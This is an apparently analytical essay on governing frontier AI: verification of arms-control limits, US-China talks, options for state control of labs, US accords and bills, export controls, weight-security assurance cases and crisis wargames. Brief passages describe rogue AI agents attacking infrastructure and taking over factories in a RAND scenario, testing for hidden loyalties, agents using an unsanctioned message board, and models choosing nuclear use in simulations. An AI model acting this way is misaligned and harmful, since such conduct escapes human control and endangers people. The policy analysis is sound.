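Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think agreed limits on AI development are misguided. They note that the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change an inspector could see. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts hold American companies to it. They also recall that the Allies knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing.

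Their first point is a good argument against verifying how people use AI. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to declare large training runs, since a data centre is visible regardless of what its models produce. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing is not amenable to inspection, yet they want strict export controls on chips, including those already sold. Enforcing those controls would require much of the same tracking as verifying limits on AI development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export enforcement to test methods that a later treaty could adopt.

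The Treaty of Versailles shows the danger of weak enforcement more than of weak inspection. Coe and Vaynman found that both Britain and France thought the inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted. But the Allies lacked the will to respond to violations. An AI agreement could fail the same way, so Daley wants the parties to settle the consequences of breaking the agreement in advance, starting with extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

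### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits. After the May summit in Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives a matching Chinese account.

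Trump said at the end of the visit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more and said he wasn't looking to "open it up". Daley would expect this of a leader who thinks the lead will last. Trump had also told the UN that week that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026), but no one could verify such a promise.

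The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, before a third meeting that month in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides' next step to be exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Each government would also rely on the other to report honestly.

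Wider efforts have not produced binding limits either. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

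A year is very short by the standards of arms control. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley suggests starting similar work on AI now, in much shorter cycles and unofficially if necessary. Engineers from both countries would test what each method detects, what sensitive information it exposes and how quickly it gives a warning, before their governments commit to fixed positions on terms such as the number of inspections.

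## Choosing the role of the state

Inspectors can check compliance with an AI agreement only if governments sign it and let them in. Each government also has to decide how tightly to control AI development at home, with options ranging from asking companies for promises to owning the labs.

### What only a state can do

A lab can check a job applicant's references, but it can't legally tap a suspected spy's phone. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this mattered. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who later acknowledged an affair. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply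 restricted chips to China. Outsiders can't check the officials' conclusion, but Nvidia's board opened its investigation only after the story broke.

Governments also hold secret information that labs need. An intelligence agency may know which supplier a foreign service has compromised, but a lab can't act on that until someone tells it. Evaluators also need to know the right answer to judge whether a model gives accurate advice on making a nerve agent, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise, secure computing or ability to coordinate with other countries. OpenAI would benefit from this help, but its claim is hard to dispute.

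A state can also force a careless company to meet the same standard as a careful one, stop chips at the border, and negotiate with other states that have the same powers.

The main thing governments lack is the ability to build the technology. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Michael Horowitz, describes the United States as a leading customer for AI that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Any plan that gives the state more control therefore has to explain where the state will find its experts.

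### Five degrees of control

Planners usually consider five arrangements. Under voluntary commitments, companies promise to take precautions. Under licensing and inspection, they need permission to train or release certain models. In a security partnership, intelligence agencies help guard private labs, and the labs supply the government in return. In a government-run project, the state builds advanced AI itself. Under nationalisation, it takes over the existing labs. The table gives a rough comparison.

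| Option | Security | Speed | Accountability | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Varies by company | Quick to adopt, little delay to research | Companies largely judge themselves | Neither alarming nor reassuring |
| Licensing and inspection | A minimum for every covered lab | Some delay to each model | Public rules that courts can review | Reassuring if the rules limit what labs build |
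| Security partnership | Better defence against spies | Little delay | Weak if the terms are secret | Makes labs look like part of the military |
| Government-run project | Potentially very high | Slow to start | Depends on a few cleared overseers | Looks like a bid for dominance |
| Nationalisation | Potentially very high, after a disruptive takeover | Likely to lose staff | One owner with few outside checks | Most alarming |

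Voluntary commitments can be made quickly. President Trump and six companies signed theirs ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Congress has yet to pass a law. Companies can also revise their promises as models change. The main objection is that a company can interpret its promise as it likes or abandon it when a competitor gets ahead. In September, a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that the labs' voluntary transparency is limited to what the companies allow, and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits.

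Even outside auditors may be too lenient with a lab that chooses and pays them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

If licensing requires every lab to meet the same security level before it trains a model, no lab falls behind a careless competitor by paying for security. The objection is that officials would have to judge systems that even their developers understand poorly. They might approve a dangerous model because it passed the required tests, or delay a harmless one for months. Large companies can also afford paperwork that would keep a newcomer out.

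How much this matters depends on the terms of the licence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a fairly narrow draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The much broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban superintelligence permanently and require companies to get approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing or deploying other advanced models. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, and some violators could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

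The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and would pause work on them until the new department had its staff and rules in place. The bill's sponsors would see the pause as a benefit, but its length would depend on how fast the department could hire, which has little to do with how fast researchers solve the safety problems.

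In a security partnership, the state helps labs guard against spies but leaves the research to the people who know how to do it. Governments already depend on these companies. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But each side may come to need the other too much. An agency that relies on a model has a reason to overlook its faults, and a company that relies on government contracts may find it hard to refuse an improper request.

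A government-run project could build its data centres for SL5 from the start, and would have no customers pressing for an early release. But unless the state stopped them, private labs would keep operating and compete with the project for chips and researchers. Rival states might also try to sabotage it, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned.

The best argument for nationalisation is democratic. If superintelligence could change everyone's life, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a handful of executives. A single owner could also end the race among domestic labs. However, much of a lab's value lies in what its researchers know, and they can resign if the state takes over. Nationalisation would also give the most powerful AI to a state that already commands the army and the police.

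A rough calculation with invented figures shows why better security doesn't settle the choice. Suppose that a theft of the weights would do 50 units of harm, and an illegal seizure of power by whoever controls the model would do 200.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of seizure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab | 20% | 2% | 14 |
| Government project | 5% | 6% | 14.5 |
| Government project with strong outside oversight | 5% | 3% | 8.5 |

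The government project prevents most thefts, but its expected harm is still slightly higher than the private lab's unless oversight halves the chance of a seizure. If the project also created a 5% chance of a war that did 200 units of harm, its expected harm would rise by 10, making it worse than the private lab even with that oversight.

Governments can combine these arrangements. The most defensible combination at present is probably licensing and inspection by a civilian agency, with a security partnership limited to protecting labs from spies and saboteurs. This would hold careless companies to a minimum standard without giving any one office control of the best models. A government with strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe might reasonably go further, but it would need a plan for giving the extra power back.

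### What the United States has done

In 2024, the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. The closest the government has come to one is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research, but private companies still build the frontier models.

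Government testing of AI models began as a voluntary arrangement. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes were testing unreleased models from three leading companies. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, an executive order encouraged developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before release (Government Executive, 2026).

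Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard, but the administration was blocking access to Anthropic's Mythos and the release of an OpenAI model until the end of June. With a licensing law, the companies would at least have known in advance what could get a model blocked and how to appeal.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. It commits each company to four layers of checks:

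- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage stating that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or specified testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while measuring quite different things.

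Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Hindustan Times reports that the force's charter names three vice chairs, who run the Federal Trade Commission, research and engineering at the Pentagon, and the government's personnel office. The force is to report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation.

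The force adopted the charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started the force's 120-day clock, which puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

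Clayton has spoken more sternly than that agenda suggests. MeriTalk quoted him as saying of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A day after the first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The most concrete result so far came on 3 December, when officials met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the accord easier to check. But the auditors may start work a month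 before the companies have standards to audit against, and the announcement mentions no penalty for missing a date.

Nguyen expects Clayton to let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen argues that nobody will trust six AI companies to define safety for themselves. He would add hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members, and let them take disputes to a government overseer.

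This could work better than six separate promises, but the financial model is backed by law. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join the authority, which can fine or expel them. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have far less influence over the company that most needed restraint.

### The competing proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request was modest, since a government could help develop these tools without yet deciding to use them. It carries some weight because pacing would slow many of the signatories' own work.

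Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and outlined a possible law on 30 November. The law would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, require independent tests, and let the government block unsafe models. Evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to that of employees. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

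The waiting period deals with a danger that rules about public release don't cover. A model that speeds up AI research can do so for months before any customer sees it. A wait would give evaluators time to find a hidden fault before the model helped design a successor that might inherit it.

Waiting would also use up some of the American lead. Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimate that China is seven to eight months behind. If every wait delayed the next American model by its full length and Chinese labs didn't slow down, three 90-day waits or about four 60-day waits would use up the whole lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because labs can do other useful work while they wait, and Chinese labs that learn from American models would have less to learn from. In April, the White House accused China of copying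 American systems on an "industrial scale" through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic says it already does much of what Amodei proposes, so the law might burden its competitors more. That is a reason to have someone else write the details, but it doesn't show that the measures would fail. Casar objects that slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI that people can't control.

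*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the United States treat AI much as it treats nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Within six months, government scientists and security agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners with full access to the models would work permanently inside the leading labs, as they do at big banks and nuclear plants. Military AI would have to pass independent tests. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

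The nuclear comparison is strongest for the examiners. The Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work, and an examiner inside OpenAI last May might have asked why agents were using an improvised message board. The comparison is weaker for the hazard scale. Regulators can classify a nuclear site largely by how much radioactive material it holds, because physicists can calculate what an accident would release, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI model so directly. A scale could be published within six months, but it probably wouldn't be reliable by then.

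In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the state rely mainly on cooperation. They want the NSA to extend its threat-detection work to frontier labs, and the intelligence agencies to track foreign computing, talent and research. The agencies would tie warning signs to planned responses, such as tighter export controls. CAISI would test models that companies use only internally, which existing agreements appear to leave out. They also propose at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and a reserve of experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis.

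These measures could start quickly, and most would be useful under any of the five arrangements. But CAISI would have to negotiate access to internal models, and a lab with something to hide would have the most reason to refuse. The playbook would work better if CAISI had a legal right of access.

Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and his co-authors think the United States shouldn't prepare for hostile uses of AI on its own, because the talent, chips, tools and networks behind AI are spread across many countries. They want a small coalition, surrounded by a larger group of countries that produce or supply the technology, to assess what hostile states could do with AI and to prepare defences. The coalition would need its own experts and secure computing because an enemy might build something quite unlike any company's product. It would also prepare options for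 when AI starts to speed up its own development.

A coalition can share costs, and export controls work much better when every important supplier joins. But its members can leak secrets, and each extra member slows decisions. Beijing might also see the coalition as an attempt to contain China. The US-led *Pax Silica Declaration* shows that countries will cooperate on AI supply chains, but sharing chips and minerals is easier than sharing the results of secret weapons tests.

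Most of the stricter proposals need Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin therefore expects the first laws to be narrower and bipartisan, such as a duty to protect model weights from theft, stronger export controls and perhaps protection for whistleblowers.

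### Export controls in Washington and Beijing

The main American controls cover chips and are meant to slow China by denying it computing power. Lau and colleagues report that the Megaspeed allegations have led members of both parties to demand stricter enforcement and new controls in the annual defence bill. Stricter controls could preserve American labs' lead long enough for them to slow down safely. They also make China's leaders more suspicious of American motives and encourage China to make its own chips.

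On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI technology itself. According to AsiaOne, the list has 23 entries, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

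American controls are meant to keep a rival from obtaining technology it lacks, whereas the draft Chinese controls would give Beijing a say over where its own companies' technology goes. The Chinese controls would do little to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, because they exempt models that anyone can already download. They could matter more to a country that had built its public services on a Chinese model and wanted to run the next version in its own data centres.

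Governments could also use controls in bargaining. The United States, for example, might offer to relax some chip restrictions if China accepted inspections. That works only if officials have said what the restrictions are for. If China believes the restrictions will stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions.

### When the state is the danger

A state that can protect a lab from spies can also misuse what the lab builds. Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. AI could remove much of this check on misuse by doing the work of analysts, programmers and perhaps soldiers.

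Suppose an illegal surveillance programme needs 100 staff, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it (the figures are invented). The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to about 5%, even though the officials are no worse than before.

The same applies to company executives, but a government can send the police to a company that breaks the law. If the government itself misuses AI, citizens have to rely on courts, legislators, the press and officials who refuse to obey, and secrecy weakens all of them. There may be good reasons to hide a classified programme's methods from China, but its managers can use the same secrecy rules to hide a failed safety test from Congress.

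Officials could do harm without seizing power. They could search for embarrassing material on opponents, have a model trained to favour the president's party, or threaten to delay the licence of a company whose chief executive had criticised them. A licensing agency would therefore need protection from political orders as much as from the companies it regulates.

Recent events give some reason for concern, though none shows a plan to abuse AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton's position puts the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, though the force includes civilian officials and its charter mentions civil liberties. In November, Huang resigned from Nvidia as its board reportedly prepared to remove him. Lau and colleagues report that the company reinstated him 11 days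 later, after Trump lobbied the board directly. A president who can influence the leading chip maker this way may not need formal ownership to influence a lab.

One safeguard is to base the government's powers on legislation. According to the Hindustan Times, Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A president can redirect a task force overnight, whereas legislation can define what an agency may do, who may sue it and when its powers expire. For a similar reason, Rosen and Covino want Congress to give CAISI a legal basis.

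Another safeguard is to keep the people who test a model separate from those who want to use it, so that the military isn't the only judge of whether a military model is safe. Zelikow and colleagues add that evaluators should report the risks and leave elected governments to weigh them against the benefits. The November framework would confine its examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. A court or inspector general would need to enforce that limit, because an official could describe almost any political answer from a chatbot as a security problem.

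Inside a government project, no single official should be able to change a model's goals or remove its safeguards. Changes could require approval from two people, as in a lab, but with each from a different agency. Independent testers could check the model for hidden loyalties, such as following illegal orders from one person but refusing them from everyone else.

Staff also need a safe way to report abuse. The expert panel that advised California Governor Gavin Newsom wants to extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Staff on classified projects would also need a way to report to members of Congress with the right clearances, since they could go to prison for talking to a newspaper.

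The same panel would let state officials shut down a dangerous system if its developer refused to contain it. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies can't choose the most lenient ones. Both ideas would shift power from companies to the state. An official could misuse a shutdown order against an unpopular company, so the order should lapse within days unless a judge extends it.

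It is disputed whether states such as California may make such rules. The Senate draft would override their AI laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) supports a single national law in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* because he thinks a patchwork of state laws would be costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want a federal minimum standard that states can exceed.

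Londono is right that 50 different security standards for the same data centre would waste effort. But state governments are a check on the federal government, and can investigate a company that the president wants to protect. Congress could set one standard for guarding model weights and still leave states free to protect whistleblowers and sue over harm. Until Congress passes a law, overriding the states would leave the accord as the main restraint on the six companies that signed it, which don't include Microsoft or Amazon.

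## Testing the plan with exercises and outside challenge

An AI plan may fail for a mundane reason, such as nobody knowing who can order a data centre to shut down. Planners have three ways to find such faults in advance. An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence, so that critics can see which part to dispute. A red team attacks the plan as an opponent would. An exercise makes decision-makers use the plan under pressure.

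### An assurance case for the weights

Ortega wants developers to write a "national security case", which is a kind of assurance case. In a smaller example, with an invented lab and figures, the lab claims that no criminal syndicate of the kind SL3 is meant to stop can steal its weights within the next year. As in the earlier enclave example, the network's speed is limited, so copying the 5 terabytes of weights would take about 580 days.

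The lab argues that a thief has to send a copy out over the network or carry one out of the building, and that it has blocked both routes for every copy. That argument depends on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab knows where every copy is | A weekly inventory, checked against an independent scan | An unlisted backup |
| Sending a copy out takes more than a year | Outside engineers' test of the speed limit | A second connection, or a smaller copy |
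| Nobody can carry a copy out | Disk counts and search records | A missing disk |
| The defences will stay in place all year | A new test after every change | An exception that nobody tested |

A smaller copy of the weights could defeat the second claim, which looks the safest because it depends on arithmetic rather than on alert guards. Engineers often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. Suppose the inventory lists a rounded copy that uses 4 bits for each weight instead of 16. That copy fills 1.25 terabytes, and a thief could send it out in about 145 days, so the claim fails even though the speed limit works as the engineers found. The lab could delete the rounded copy, or cut the limit from 100 to 25 kilobytes a second, which would bring the time back to about 580 days.

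Assurance cases can also mislead the people who write them. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because those involved assumed the plane was safe after 30 years of service. Naming the evidence that would defeat each claim helps only if someone other than the author looks for it.

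### Attacking the plan

A red team should move after it has seen the defences, as a real opponent would. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a game in which the United States and China each divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and AI systems used in logistics. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the American team spread its defences and the attackers then concentrated on West Coast ports. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. A defender who put three tokens on every target would use 30, and an attacker could then win one target with six.

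The red team also needs freedom to choose its route of attack. A team told to test only Anthropic's own software might have reported that the defences held, and missed the route through suppliers that Cathedral found.

Red teams can test a plan's assumptions as well as its security controls. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* adapts assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for the US Army in the 1990s. Over one or two days, 12 to 24 specialists look back from an imagined future and judge how well different command structures would have coped. Similarly, a lab could ask its staff to imagine that a rival stole the model last year and to identify which of their assumptions turned out to be wrong.

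A red team's failure to find a flaw is only limited reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has a 40% chance of a serious flaw and that the team would find such a flaw half the time. If it finds none, the chance of a flaw falls to 25%. If a second, independent and equally capable team also finds none, the chance falls to about 14%. An outsider should always ask how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one.

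### Who has rehearsed an AI crisis

RAND has run the largest series of exercises on advanced AI. In a typical Day After AGI exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. They recommend a response to a crisis, then learn that the crisis has worsened or taken an unexpected turn. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

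Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report four runs of an exercise, which began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players thought that the United States should respond to an attack by China with a show of force around Taiwan, but that it would need China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI were responsible. The United States could hardly make that show of force while also asking China for help.

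A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were taking over factories. Every group wanted to hit back at the agents and shut down infected machines, but the players didn't think the government had the means or a plan to do so. Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs to identify attackers faster, back up critical infrastructure and write its response plan beforehand. They also recorded steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

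In *Cyber Surprise*, a wargame RAND ran six times in 2025, China uses a new AI system to close the security holes through which American spies watch its networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, even though they didn't know who had launched the attacks or how far comparable American models had progressed. Their haste supports the worry that a state that expects to fall behind will take risks, though sabotage in a game is very different from a decision to go to war.

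*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario, in which players' earlier beliefs strongly affected their choices. China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims like the company's quickly.

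### Exercises in 2026

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played through a crisis closer to current events. Groups of 15 to 20 officials acted as a cabinet whose government had funded an AI company. Criminals were using the company's model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring the first company no longer gave the government control.

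The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also depended on the company's account of how dangerous its model was. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials wanted thresholds set in advance and models tested by independent experts.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China exploits American anger over AI and job losses, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players had trouble telling protest from foreign interference in time to respond. RAND recommends faster attribution and clearer lines between federal officials and state officials, who may be the first to face such a campaign.

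A further 26 games on economic disruption ran until May 2026. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, players feared that adopting AI quickly would destabilise the country and adopting it slowly would let China get ahead, and they found no easy way to avoid both risks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also draws on 26 games, but the two reports share a scenario, so adding the totals could count some games twice.

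RAND has also begun playing Breakwater, a game about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) appropriately presents the early lessons as observations and hypotheses, since the game has been played only a few times.

### Workshops and longer games

Canada tried a slower format on 26 March 2025, when the think tank CIGI and the government's Privy Council Office brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa for a day. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five versions of 2030 that the group considered. In the mildest, AI progress has stalled. In the next, AI below human level has spread through a society that depends on it too much. In the other three, there are several superintelligences that people can control,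 a single one that people can control, or one or more that nobody can control.

The workshop compared policies across different futures and did not test decisions under time pressure. The organisers listed "no regrets" policies that would help in most of the futures, such as monitoring AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They also listed "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one future. One example is the ability to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is evidence that people can control it. Planners would normally hold the bets in reserve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may need to start on both kinds of policy now, because superintelligence could arrive within five years.

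In Intelligence Rising, participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu during an AI race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity repeatedly affected who was ahead. The facilitators concluded that races are destabilising and that cooperation is crucial. These conclusions rest on the recollections of people who influenced how each game went.

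The charity behind the game has since built another, Science 2030, about AI in scientific research. It planned to demonstrate the new game in London in June 2026 with Google DeepMind and a British research agency, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

### What a game can and cannot show

A single game can reveal a gap in a plan. If no player knows who has the authority to disconnect a water plant, the organisers can find out whether anyone does by asking the government's lawyers. They need to ask because players may not know about powers the government already has. This may have happened in the four Robot Insurgency runs, where analysts filled 33 of the 50 places and current or former officials only 17.

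Games can also show how long decisions take. An organiser can time each approval and compare it with the speed of the attack. If a lab needs 40 minutes to approve a shutdown, that is useful to know even if the simulated attack was far-fetched.

Misread signals are hard to find without testing a plan on other people, because its author knows what each step is supposed to mean. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong recalls a game between countries with autonomous weapons. The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but the machines escalated in ways the players hadn't expected and couldn't manage, and the first human deaths changed the course of the game.

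Games can't show how likely these outcomes are. If players chose sabotage in four of six games, the true rate of sabotage could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%, even if the games were a random sample of real crises. They wouldn't be a random sample, because all six groups would have played the same scenario, written to produce a crisis.

### Designers and players

Designers influence the result most directly when they step in during play. In a crisis game reported by William & Mary, an American university, the organisers guided the Chinese side's escalation until a local commander sank an American ship. This is a legitimate way to force a hard decision on the American team, but it is not evidence of what a Chinese commander would do.

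Assumptions can have the same effect less visibly. In the Canadian scenarios, whoever controls a superintelligence is effectively all-powerful against anyone who doesn't. Fearon disputes this premise in an argument about nuclear weapons. A group that accepts the premise will probably conclude that the world needs strong international control, so that conclusion can't count as independent evidence for it.

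A sponsor can reduce this bias by asking a sceptic to write one of the scenarios, or by making the alarm false in some runs without telling the players. RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, perhaps letting players identify the attacker quickly. If they still couldn't agree on a response, faster attribution would be a less valuable investment than the first four groups believed.

Players know that nobody will die and that they won't have to defend their choices at an election, which may make them bolder than real leaders. They also know that something is about to go wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such warning in June 2026, when they advised that the hacking test needn't stop. An unannounced drill better tests whether people notice a problem, but it can be mistaken for a real emergency. On 9 November 1979, American fighter aircraft took off after a recorded exercise scenario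 was transmitted as a real missile attack. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that other checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Organisers should therefore label exercise messages permanently and keep them off the systems that trigger real responses.

### Language models as players

Language models can play a game hundreds of times for the price of one meeting of former ministers, but they may not play as ministers would. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly resembled the experts but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that planners can't get a varied group of simulated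 players just by describing them differently.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. Before language models existed, the US military tried replacing human players with computer models. Play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased, according to work cited in *Human vs. Machine*.

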